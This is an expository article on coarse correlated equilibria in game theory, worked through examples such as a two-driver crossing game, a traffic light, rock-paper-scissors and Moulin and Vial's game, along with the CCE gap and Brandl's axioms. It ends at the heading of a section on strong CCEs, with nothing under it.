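# Coarse Correlated Equilibria: Definition, the CCE Gap, and the Relation to Nash Equilibria

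## What is a Nash equilibrium of a finite game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what everyone chooses. An equilibrium is a way of playing in which no player can gain by deviating alone. The best-known kind is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which the players choose independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a looser kind that lets the players' choices depend on a common signal, and requires only that no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but many games have CCEs that are not Nash equilibria. The CCE gap measures how far a way of playing is from being a CCE.

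### Players, actions and payoffs

A finite game has n players. Each player i has a finite set of actions, A_i, and picks one without seeing what the others pick. A list of actions, one per player, is an action profile, a = (a_1, …, a_n), and a_-i is the same list without player i's entry. Each player also has a payoff function, u_i, which assigns a number to every action profile; higher numbers are better for that player. Nash (1951) defined a finite game in the same way in *Non-Cooperative Games*, but called actions "pure strategies".

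The running example is a game between two drivers who arrive at a crossing from different roads. Each chooses Stop or Go. If both stop, each gets 0. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10. In the table, driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver 2: Stop | Driver 2: Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
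| **Driver 1: Go** | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy s_i is a probability distribution over player i's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. When every player uses a mixed strategy, player i's expected payoff is the average of u_i over all action profiles, each weighted by its probability:

u_i(s) = Σ_a s_1(a_1) × … × s_n(a_n) × u_i(a)

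The probabilities multiply because the players randomise separately. In the crossing game, suppose driver 1 goes with probability p and driver 2 with probability q. Driver 1 then crosses alone with probability p(1 − q) and crashes with probability pq, and stopping always pays 0, so

driver 1's expected payoff = p(1 − q) − 10pq = p(1 − 11q).

By symmetry, driver 2's expected payoff is q(1 − 11p). For a fixed q, driver 1's expected payoff is linear in p. In any finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities when the other players' strategies are fixed.

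Players compare strategies by expected payoff, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If a crash has a payoff of −10, a driver is indifferent between stopping and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of a clear road and a 1/11 chance of a crash.

### Joint distributions and their marginals

We can also describe play without specifying strategies, using a joint distribution σ that assigns a probability σ(a) to each action profile a. These probabilities add up to 1. Player i's expected payoff under σ is Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a). The players need not act independently. Driver 1 may be more likely to go when driver 2 stops, for instance because both are looking at the same signal.

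The marginal σ_i is the distribution of player i's action under σ. The probability that player i plays a_i is the sum of σ(a) over all profiles a that include a_i. With two players, the marginals of the individual players are the row and column totals of the table. The marginal σ_-i is the joint distribution of all the other players' actions. With two players, it is the other player's marginal. With three or more, σ_-i keeps any correlation among the other players but not their correlation with player i.

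A joint distribution is a product distribution when the probability of every action profile equals the product of the marginals, σ(a) = σ_1(a_1) × … × σ_n(a_n), so that the players' actions are mutually independent. Mixed strategies always generate a product distribution, and every product distribution comes from exactly one profile of mixed strategies, its marginals. Independence between each pair of players does not guarantee a product distribution. If two drivers each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go, and a third goes exactly when the coins match, any two of the three act independently, but the first two drivers' actions determine the third's.

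Marginals alone do not determine the joint distribution. For example, a pair of marginals from QuantEcon's online lecture *Elementary Probability with Matrices* can describe the two drivers, with driver 1 stopping with probability 0.6 and driver 2 with probability 0.3. If they act independently, the joint distribution is:

| | Driver 2: Stop | Driver 2: Go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Stop** | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
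| **Driver 1: Go** | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

QuantEcon pairs it with a second joint distribution that has the same totals.

| | Driver 2: Stop | Driver 2: Go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Stop** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Driver 1: Go** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

An observer who watched only one driver could not tell the two tables apart, because each driver's probability of stopping is the same in both. But driver 1 expects 0.12 − 2.8 = −2.68 under the first and −4 under the second, because crashes are more frequent there. Both tables belong to a family with the same stopping probabilities. If t is the probability that both drivers stop, the other three cells are 0.6 − t, 0.3 − t and 0.1 + t, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Driver 1's expected payoff is −0.7 − 11t, so it falls from −0.7 to −4 as t rises. Only t =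 0.18 gives a product distribution.

### Nash equilibrium

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced the equilibrium through the idea of countering. One profile of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a profile that counters itself. In current terms, a profile of mixed strategies s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i′,

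u_i(s_i, s_-i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_-i).

At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. This means no player can gain from a unilateral deviation, which is a change of strategy by one player while the rest keep theirs.

We only need to check the inequality against a player's finitely many actions, even though the player has infinitely many mixed strategies. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If no single action does better than s_i, no mixture does either. Nash used the same averaging to show that, at an equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to the other players' strategies. Otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability away from the worse action. In the lecture slides *General Sum Games*, Kandasamy calls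 this the indifference principle and uses it to find equilibria in which a player mixes, by looking for strategies of the other players that make that player indifferent between the actions in the mix.

The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Kandasamy's numbers, two suspects each serve three years if both betray the other and one year if both stay loyal. If only one betrays, that suspect goes free and the other serves five years. Betraying is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual betrayal. Both would prefer mutual loyalty, but neither can bring it about by changing only their own choice.

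Players in a Nash equilibrium also randomise independently. Nash assumed that they act without communicating or forming coalitions, and each player's mixed strategy is a private randomisation. A Nash equilibrium therefore always generates a product distribution. We also call a product distribution a Nash equilibrium when its marginals, taken as mixed strategies, form one.

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Nash proved this in 1950 with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and again in 1951 with Brouwer's. The theorem requires mixed strategies because some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In another of Kandasamy's examples, a driver chooses between a legal and an illegal parking spot while an inspector decides whether to inspect. If the driver parks legally, the inspector prefers not to inspect, but then the driver prefers the illegal spot. If the driver parks illegally,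 the inspector prefers to inspect, but then the driver prefers the legal spot. No pair of pure strategies is therefore an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the driver parks legally with probability 0.8 and the inspector stays away with probability 0.9.

A game that is not finite may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because whatever the opponent does, a player can improve their odds by naming a higher number. The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in a finite game, but some games have more, such as the crossing game, which has three.

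### The equilibria of the crossing game

Driver 1's expected payoff is p(1 − 11q). If q is below 1/11, then 1 − 11q is positive and the best response is to go with certainty, p = 1. If q is above 1/11, then 1 − 11q is negative and the best response is p = 0. If q is 1/11, the payoff is 0 for every p, so every p is a best response. The same holds for Driver 2 with p and q exchanged.

An equilibrium is a pair (p, q) in which each is a best response to the other. We can find all the equilibria by considering each possible value of q.

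- If q is less than 1/11, then p = 1. Driver 2's best response to a driver who always goes is q = 0, which is consistent. So driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops.
- If q is greater than 1/11, then p = 0, and driver 2's best response is q = 1. So driver 2 goes and driver 1 stops.
- If q = 1/11, driver 2 is mixing, which is a best response only when driver 2 is indifferent, and that happens only at p = 1/11. So each driver goes with probability 1/11.

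There are no other equilibria. Martin, in *Notes on Nash Equilibrium*, makes the same argument for Chicken, a similar game in which two drivers head straight for each other and a driver who swerves alone loses a point. Chicken also has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium.

None of the three equilibria is attractive at a busy crossing. In each pure equilibrium, one driver always gets 1 and the other always waits, and something outside the game has to determine which of the two equilibria the drivers are in. Yielding to the driver on the right would settle this for two cars, but Karlin and Peres (2016) note in *Game Theory, Alive* that the rule is problematic at a four-way intersection, where every driver may have somebody on the right.

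The mixed equilibrium gives both drivers the same expected payoff, but that payoff is 0, no better than stopping every time. Both stop with probability 100/121 (about 83%), each crosses alone with probability 10/121, and they crash with probability 1/121 (just under 1%). Each driver's expected gain from crossing alone cancels the expected loss from crashing.

Making the crash worse makes it rarer but leaves each driver's expected payoff at 0. If a crash has payoff −c, the indifference condition is (1 − q) − cq = 0, so each driver goes with probability 1/(1 + c). *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) sets the crash payoff at −5, which gives a probability of 1/6. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) sets it at −100, which gives 1/101, and both drivers stay still about 98% of the time.

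### A traffic light

A traffic light at the crossing now shows Stop to driver 1 and Go to driver 2 with probability 1/2, and the reverse with probability 1/2. If both drivers obey, the joint distribution of their actions is as follows.

| | Driver 2: Stop | Driver 2: Go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Stop** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Driver 1: Go** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Total** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

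The drivers never crash, one of them always crosses, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. This arrangement treats both drivers equally, as the mixed equilibrium does, and its total expected payoff is 1, as in the pure equilibria.

Independent choices cannot produce the traffic light's distribution. Suppose driver 1 goes with probability p and driver 2 independently goes with probability q. Under the light, the drivers never both go, so pq = 0, and at least one driver never goes. They also never both stop, so (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0, and at least one driver always goes. The only solutions are p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1. Each puts all the probability on a single outcome, whereas the light puts probability 1/2 on each of two outcomes.

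Copying the light's marginals does not help either. If each driver tosses a private coin to decide whether to go, each of the four cells has probability 1/4, so they crash a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of −2.25. More generally, if both go independently with the same probability p, exactly one of them crosses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, compared with 1 under the light.

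The light's distribution is an even mixture of the two pure Nash equilibria. Each of those is a product distribution, but the mixture is not, because the drivers need a common signal to know which of the two they are in. Mehta stresses in *Incentives and Machine Learning* that the obstacle is the independence that Nash equilibrium requires. The proof above does not use the payoffs, so changing the rewards or the crash penalty could not make this distribution a Nash equilibrium. In the crossing game, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker kind of equilibrium.

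## What is a coarse correlated equilibrium?

A mediator can coordinate the players in any finite game, as the traffic light coordinates drivers at the crossing. The procedure behind a coarse correlated equilibrium has four steps.

1. The mediator announces a joint distribution σ over action profiles, so every player knows σ.
2. Each player either commits to follow the mediator's recommendation or picks a fixed action instead. No player has seen a recommendation yet.
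3. The mediator draws an action profile a from σ and privately recommends a_i to each player i who committed.
4. The players who committed play their recommendations, and anyone who stayed out plays the action they picked.

The joint distribution σ is a CCE if no player can raise their expected payoff by staying out while all the others commit. At the crossing, a driver who commits to the traffic light has an expected payoff of 1/2. A driver who decides in advance to go meets another driver who goes half the time, so their expected payoff is 1/2 − 5 = −4.5. A driver who decides in advance to stop gets 0. Both drivers prefer to commit, so the light's distribution is a CCE.

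Papers differ on what happens after a player commits. In *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019), the player privately receives a recommendation. In *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2022), the mediator's device chooses the action for the player. The players face the same choice in both versions, so the condition on σ is the same. A player who does not commit learns nothing about the draw, while the others still act on it.

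### The condition on the joint distribution

A player i who commits expects Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a). If player i always plays b_i instead, the other players' actions still follow the marginal σ_-i. So σ is a CCE if, for every player i and every action b_i in A_i,

Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_{a_-i} σ_-i(a_-i) u_i(b_i, a_-i).

The left side depends on the whole joint distribution, including any correlation between player i's action and the other players' actions, but the right side depends only on σ_-i because player i's action there is fixed.

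Player i's deviation gain, δ_i, is the maximum of the right side over all actions b_i, minus the left side. A CCE is a joint distribution under which no player's deviation gain is positive. Under the traffic light, each driver's best fixed action is to stop, so δ_i = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. An approximate CCE allows a small positive gain.

A player who stays out could also randomise, but checking fixed actions is enough because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions. The same is true for a Nash equilibrium. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) uses this averaging to extend a player's regret from single actions to mixed ones.

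### The set of CCEs is a polytope

The payoffs in a given game are constants, so both sides of the inequality are linear in the probabilities σ(a). There is one inequality for each action of each player. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to 1. The joint distributions that satisfy these finitely many linear conditions form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

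Convexity means that any mixture of two CCEs is also a CCE. If σ and τ both satisfy the inequalities, mixing them averages both sides of each inequality with the same weights, so the mixture satisfies them too. Nash equilibria lack this property. For example, the traffic light's distribution is an even mixture of two Nash equilibria but is not a Nash equilibrium.

For the crossing game we can work out the whole polytope. Let w be the probability that both drivers stop, x that only driver 2 goes, y that only driver 1 goes, and z that they crash. Driver 1 expects y − 10z from committing, 0 from always stopping, and (w + y) − 10(x + z) from always going. Committing is at least as good as both alternatives when

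y ≥ 10z and 10x ≥ w.

Driver 2's conditions are the same with x and y exchanged, so x ≥ 10z and 10y ≥ w. These four inequalities define a polytope with five corners.

| Corner | Both stop (w) | Only 2 goes (x) | Only 1 goes (y) | Crash (z) | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash, driver 1 goes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Pure Nash, driver 2 goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mixed Nash | 100/121 | 10/121 | 10/121 | 1/121 | 0, 0 |
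| No crashes, mostly waiting | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12, 1/12 |
| Somebody always goes | 0 | 10/21 | 10/21 | 1/21 | 0, 0 |

Every CCE of the game is a weighted average of the five corners, which include the three Nash equilibria. The last two rows are CCEs that the drivers could not produce by choosing independently.

### Correlated equilibrium

*Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (2014) presents the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and the correlated equilibrium (CE) as models of the same mediator, who recommends an action to each player. In a CCE, players decide whether to follow their recommendation before seeing it, so their only alternative is to switch to one fixed action. Players in a CE see the recommendation first and can respond to each one differently.

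A recommendation carries information about the others. A player who hears a_i can work out the conditional probability of each a_-i, which is σ(a_i, a_-i) divided by σ_i(a_i). In a CE, a_i must be a best response to that conditional distribution. As Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, points out, multiplying through by σ_i(a_i) removes the division. The condition is then that, for every player i and every pair of actions a_i and b_i,

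Σ_{a_-i} σ(a_i, a_-i) [u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(b_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0.

If the mediator never recommends a_i, the sum is zero and the condition holds automatically. The traffic light satisfies this condition. A driver who sees Stop knows the other driver is going, and a driver who sees Go knows the other is stopping, so obeying is the best response to either signal.

Every CE is a CCE. To prove it, fix a player i and an action b_i, and add up the CE inequalities for that b_i over all recommendations a_i. Each is at least zero, so the total is too:

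Σ_a σ(a) [u_i(a) − u_i(b_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0.

Moving the second term to the right side gives Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_a σ(a) u_i(b_i, a_-i). The payoff on the right does not depend on a_i, so summing over a_i replaces σ with the marginal σ_-i and gives the CCE inequality. A player who cannot gain by switching to b_i after any recommendation therefore cannot gain by committing to b_i regardless of the recommendation.

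The converse does not hold, because the CCE inequality only requires the sum to be at least zero, and some of its terms can still be negative. A player may gain by switching to b_i after one recommendation and lose by switching to it after another.

However, the two concepts coincide when each player has two actions, as Forges and Ray (2024) note in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. The term where a_i and b_i are the same action is zero, because the "switch" changes nothing. With two actions, only one other term remains, so the sum equals that term. The five-cornered polytope of the crossing game is therefore also its set of CEs, and we need a game where at least one player has three or more actions to tell the concepts apart.

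Roth states the difference between a CE and a CCE in terms of modification rules, which specify the action a player takes after each recommendation. In a CE, no modification rule increases the player's expected payoff, while in a CCE this need only hold for constant rules, which prescribe the same action after every recommendation. With three actions, there are 27 rules, and three are constant. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2026 tutorial on regret, adds that verifying a CE only requires checking the rules that change a single recommendation, of which there are six per player in this case.

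### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the mediator picks each of the six outcomes that aren't ties with probability 1/6.

| | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper | Player 2: Scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Rock** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Player 1: Paper** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Player 1: Scissors** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
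| **Total** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each player wins three of the six outcomes and loses the other three, so each has an expected payoff of 0. A player who instead always plays Rock faces Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability 1/3 each, for an expected payoff of (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. The same is true of Paper and Scissors. No fixed action does better than committing to the distribution, so it is a CCE, and both players' deviation gains are exactly zero.

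This distribution is not a CE. A player who is told to play Rock knows that the opponent will play Paper or Scissors, each with probability 1/2. Rock loses to Paper and beats Scissors, so its expected payoff is 0. Scissors beats Paper and ties with Scissors, so its expected payoff is 1/2, and the player gains 1/2 by switching to it.

The next table shows why the CCE inequality holds despite this. For each recommendation, it gives player 1's expected payoff from following the recommendation and from playing Scissors.

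| Recommendation | Opponent plays | Follow | Play Scissors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper or Scissors | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Paper | Rock or Scissors | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | Rock or Paper | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three recommendations are equally likely, so the gain after Rock and the loss after Paper cancel. A player who could react to each recommendation would keep the gain and avoid the loss by switching from Rock to Scissors, from Scissors to Paper, and from Paper to Rock. That player would win half the time and tie the other half.

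If the mediator instead gives all nine outcomes probability 1/9, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a player can no longer gain by deviating from a recommendation. Each player still uses every action a third of the time, but a player told to play Rock now learns nothing about the opponent's action.

### What holds the players to their choice?

After receiving a recommendation, a player in a CCE may wish they had not committed to following it. *The power of mediators* (2025) describes the mediator as having "somewhat unnatural power" to force players to follow recommendations once they receive them. *Introduction* also gives the need for a binding mechanism as a reason a CCE is harder to justify than a CE in some applications.

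Skyrms (2023), in *Quasi-Conventions*, compares the CE to mediation and the CCE to arbitration. People can reject a mediator's proposal after hearing it, but they agree to accept an arbitrator's decision before they hear it. Skyrms illustrates the difference with a traffic light that has a yellow phase. Each driver can go, proceed with caution, or stop. The payoffs are symmetric, and driver 1's are as follows:

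| Driver 1's action | Driver 2: Go | Driver 2: Caution | Driver 2: Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Caution** | 1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With probability 2/3, the light shows green to one driver and red to the other. With probability 1/3, it shows yellow to one and red to the other. In both cases, each driver is equally likely to get the red. A driver who obeys the light gets about 4.33 on average. The same driver would get 4 by always going, about 3.68 by always proceeding with caution, and 3 by always stopping, so the light's distribution is a CCE. But a driver who sees yellow knows that the other driver has red, and would get 7 by going instead of 6 by proceeding with caution. Drivers who can act on what they see will therefore ignore the yellow light unless something outside the game, such as a fine, makes them obey it.

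Skyrms finds the same structure in everyday lotteries over unpleasant tasks. Everyone may prefer drawing lots to the alternative, but the loser would still rather not do the task. Skyrms calls these pressures "strains of commitment", a phrase from John Rawls, and concludes that a CCE alone is too unstable to count as a social convention, though it can be part of a larger convention.

Commitment is more plausible when the players are organisations under an agreement. Dokka and colleagues study countries that decide how far to cut their emissions. An agency recommends a level to each signatory, and the countries simultaneously decide whether to follow its recommendations or act on their own. Dokka and colleagues concede that the step from CE to CCE is harder to interpret than the step from Nash equilibrium to CE.

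### From Hannan to Moulin and Vial

The same inequality also applies without a mediator or commitment, and it first appeared in such a setting. In 1957 James Hannan studied a player who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. The player's regret for an action is the average payoff they would have received by always playing it in past rounds, minus the average payoff they actually received. Hannan showed that a player can choose actions so that no regret stays positive in the long run, whatever the opponents do.

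The record of a repeated game gives a joint distribution in which the probability of each action profile is the share of rounds in which it occurred. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk define regret for any joint distribution, and a player's largest regret equals the deviation gain δ_i. This distribution is therefore a CCE if and only if no player has positive regret for any action. Players don't have to honour a commitment in this case, because the rounds are already over.

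Forges and Ray observe that Hannan was not trying to relax correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann did not introduce until 1974. Aumann let players base their actions on private information about a random event. In one example, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. The players can use these signals to get an expected payoff of 5 each, more than either gets in any Nash equilibrium of that game. Robert Rosenthal coined the term "correlated equilibrium" in an article published the same year.

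In Aumann's original formulation, players choose their actions based on signals, and no mediator recommends actions. This is equivalent to the version with a mediator, because a mediator can replace any system of signals by telling each player only the action that their signal would lead them to choose. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) later derived the concept from individual rationality, meaning that each player maximises expected utility given their information.

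Moulin and Vial introduced the CCE in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). They wanted to know in which games correlation cannot improve on a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, and they allowed a broader class of correlation schemes than Aumann had. Forges and Ray describe the construction as an enlarged game in which each player either commits to a correlation device, which then selects the player's action, or chooses an action personally. The device's joint distribution over actions is a CCE if universal commitment is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game. This is the modern definition, although Moulin and Vial did not use the modern name or refer to regret.

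Forges and Ray reproduce Moulin and Vial's example, in which each player has three actions.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only CE, and so the only Nash equilibrium, is Top and Left, which pays each player 3. Suppose instead that the device chooses each of the three diagonal outcomes with probability 1/3. Player 1 expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 from committing, compared with 8/3 from always playing Top or always playing Middle, and 1 from always playing Bottom. Player 2 also expects 4 from committing and at most 8/3 from not committing. The device therefore yields a CCE that both players prefer to the CE. It is not itself a CE, because player 1 would decline a recommendation to play Bottom if allowed to. On hearing it, player 1 would know that player 2 was playing Right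 and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2.

The concept has several names. Moulin and Vial described their version only as a simple extension of Aumann's correlation schemes, and later authors wrote "weak correlated equilibrium". According to Forges and Ray, "coarse correlated equilibrium" appears in a 2004 book by Peyton Young, after researchers on learning had rediscovered the concept as the "Hannan set". The Hannan set is the set of all CCEs of a game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also define a *reduced* Hannan set, which contains only the CCEs in which every player's deviation gain is zero. The rock-paper-scissors distribution is in the reduced set, but the traffic light's is not, because each driver would lose 1/2 even with the best fixed deviation.

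### Brandl's axioms

In this setting, a solution concept is a rule that assigns a set of joint distributions to every finite game. Nash equilibrium, CE and CCE are examples. In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, Brandl (2026) shows that CE is the only solution concept that satisfies one short list of axioms and that CCE is the only one that satisfies another. CCE therefore has its own axiomatic justification, even though its inequality is a weakening of the CE inequality.

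The two lists share four axioms. First, every game must have at least one solution. Second, if a sequence of games and a sequence of their solutions both converge, the limiting distribution must solve the limiting game. Third, any mixture of two solutions of a game must also be a solution of that game. The fourth axiom, consistency, concerns uncertainty about payoffs. If a joint distribution solves two games with the same actions, it must also solve any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs.

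For example, suppose a crash has a payoff of −10 for each driver on a dry road and −20 on an icy one. The traffic light's distribution is a CCE in both cases, so by consistency it must also be a CCE when the drivers do not know whether the road is icy. CCEs satisfy this axiom because the inequality is linear in both the payoffs and the probabilities.

The lists differ over duplicate actions, which Brandl calls clones. Suppose player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 gets 1 from Up and Left or from Down and Right, and 0 otherwise, while player 2 always gets 0. If player 1 always plays Up and player 2 plays Left half the time, the result is both a CE and a CCE, since Up and Down each give player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2. Now suppose we add an action Up′ with the same payoffs as Up and divide Up's probability between the two as follows.

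| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| **Up′** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0 |

When player 1 hears Up′, they now know that player 2 will play Right, so they get 0 from Up′ and would get 1 from Down. The new distribution is therefore not a CE, but it is still a CCE, because player 1 still expects 1/2 from committing and 1/2 from any fixed action.

The same holds in every game. Moving probability between clones doesn't change a player's expected payoff from committing or from any fixed action. CCEs therefore satisfy an axiom that Brandl calls strong consequentialism, which requires any division of probability between clones to be acceptable. CEs satisfy only ordinary consequentialism, which covers divisions in a fixed ratio. For example, if the mediator had split Up's probability two to one in both columns, neither label would have carried information about player 2's action,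 and the distribution would have remained a CE.

In exchange, the CCE satisfies a weaker rationality axiom. Brandl's full version forbids any probability on a strictly dominated action, one that gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the opponents do. CEs satisfy the full version, but a CCE can put probability on such actions. The weak version requires only that an action has positive probability if it strictly dominates all of the player's other actions. A CCE gives such an action probability 1, since otherwise the player would gain by committing to it in advance.

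No solution concept satisfies full rationality, strong consequentialism and the four shared axioms together, so replacing weak rationality with full rationality does not give a stricter kind of CCE. Full rationality, ordinary consequentialism and the shared axioms already single out CE, and CE fails the clone test.

Brandl interprets the axioms as assumptions about how players respond to a mediator. Under ordinary consequentialism, players treat two recommendations alike if they have the same payoffs and carry the same information. Under strong consequentialism, they treat them alike even when the information differs, which makes sense only if the players have committed beforehand or ignore what the recommendation reveals. The choice between the two concepts therefore depends on whether players can use what they learn from their recommendations.

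Brandl shows that weak rationality is the only axiom on the CCE list that excludes the rule of selecting whichever joint distributions maximise the players' total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule would select mutual loyalty, although betrayal is better for each suspect whatever the other does. It is not known whether the characterisation of CCE also needs the axioms on continuity and mixtures.

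## What does the CCE gap measure?

The CCE gap measures how much a joint distribution violates the CCE inequalities. It is the most that any player could gain by staying out and playing one fixed action. The inequalities only determine whether a distribution is a CCE, while the gap also distinguishes small violations from large ones. For example, a learning algorithm may only come close to a CCE, or a mediator may announce a distribution that gives one player a slight reason to stay out.

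### From deviation gains to the gap

Player i's deviation gain is the best expected payoff from a fixed action (the deviation payoff) minus the expected payoff from following σ (the commitment payoff):

δ_i(σ) = max_{b_i} Σ_{a_-i} σ_-i(a_-i) u_i(b_i, a_-i) − Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a).

For a number ε ≥ 0, σ is an epsilon-CCE (ε-CCE) if every player's deviation gain is at most ε. The CCE gap is the smallest ε for which this is true:

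CCE gap(σ) = max(0, δ_1(σ), …, δ_n(σ)).

The gap is zero exactly when σ is a CCE. When it is positive, it equals the smallest payoff penalty for opting out of σ that would remove every player's incentive to do so.

In the crossing game, let x, y and z again be the probabilities that only driver 2 goes, that only driver 1 goes and that they crash. Driver 2 goes with probability q = x + z, so driver 1's gain is

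δ_1 = max(0, 1 − 11q) − (y − 10z).

Driver 2's gain has the same form, with x and y swapped. Next, we compare the traffic light with two drivers who each toss a private coin.

| For each driver | Traffic light | Independent coins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff from always stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff from always going | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Commitment payoff | 1/2 | −2.25 |
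| Deviation gain | −1/2 | 2.25 |

The CCE gap is 0 for the light and 2.25 for the coins. Both have the same marginals, so the deviation payoff is 0 in both cases, and the gaps differ only because the commitment payoffs differ.

A faulty light covers the cases between these two. Suppose it shows Go to both drivers with probability t, shows Stop to both with probability t, and otherwise works normally. Each driver goes half the time, so the deviation payoff is still 0. The commitment payoff is (1/2 − t) − 10t, so each driver's gain from deviating is 11t − 1/2. The coins correspond to t = 1/4. The gain is zero at t = 1/22, so the drivers would still commit to a light that causes a crash about 4.5% of the time. At t = 1/2, the drivers always do the same thing, and the gap is 5.

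With three or more players, σ_-i has to keep the correlation among a player's opponents. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, warn against replacing it with a combination of the opponents' separate marginals. For example, suppose a bystander at the crossing can bet that exactly one driver will go, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Under the joint distribution, the drivers follow the working traffic light and the bystander never bets. Exactly one driver always goes, so the bystander would gain 1 by betting. If we used the drivers' separate marginals instead, exactly one driver would go only half the time, and we would wrongly calculate the bystander's gain as 0.

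The gap measures incentives to deviate, so a small gap doesn't imply high payoffs. The traffic light and the mixed Nash equilibrium both have a gap of zero, but each driver's expected payoff is 1/2 under the light and 0 in the mixed equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller et al., 2021) therefore reports the players' expected payoffs alongside the gap. The gap is a difference in payoffs, so it doesn't measure the distance between σ and the nearest exact CCE.

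### Why a gain can be negative

A negative gain means that even the best fixed action would leave the player worse off than following the correlated play. This is possible only if the player's own action is correlated with the other players' actions.

Let v_i(b_i) be player i's expected payoff from always playing b_i against σ_-i. If player i's action is independent of the others' actions, the commitment payoff is a weighted average of these values, so the best fixed action does at least as well as committing. Under a product distribution, every player's gain from switching to their best fixed action is therefore zero or positive, and the CCE gap equals the Nash gap.

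For any other distribution, we can compare σ with what would happen if player i kept the same marginal but drew the action independently. Let m_i = Σ_{b_i} σ_i(b_i) v_i(b_i) be player i's expected payoff in that case. Adding and subtracting m_i gives

δ_i(σ) = [max_{b_i} v_i(b_i) − m_i] − [Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a) − m_i].

The left bracket is the gain under independent play, which is never negative, and the right bracket is the value of the correlation to player i. In the traffic light example, each driver's gain under independent play would be 2.25. The correlation raises the commitment payoff from −2.25 to 1/2, so its value is 2.75 and the gain is 2.25 − 2.75 = −1/2. Gains can be negative because a player who stays out gives up the whole value of the correlation, as Marris and colleagues also explain.

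But correlation does not always help. When the faulty light always gives both drivers the same signal, correlation lowers each driver's payoff by 2.75 and raises the gain from 2.25 to 5. In the rock-paper-scissors distribution without ties, the players' actions are correlated, but both bracketed terms are zero, so the gain is too.

### Strong CCEs

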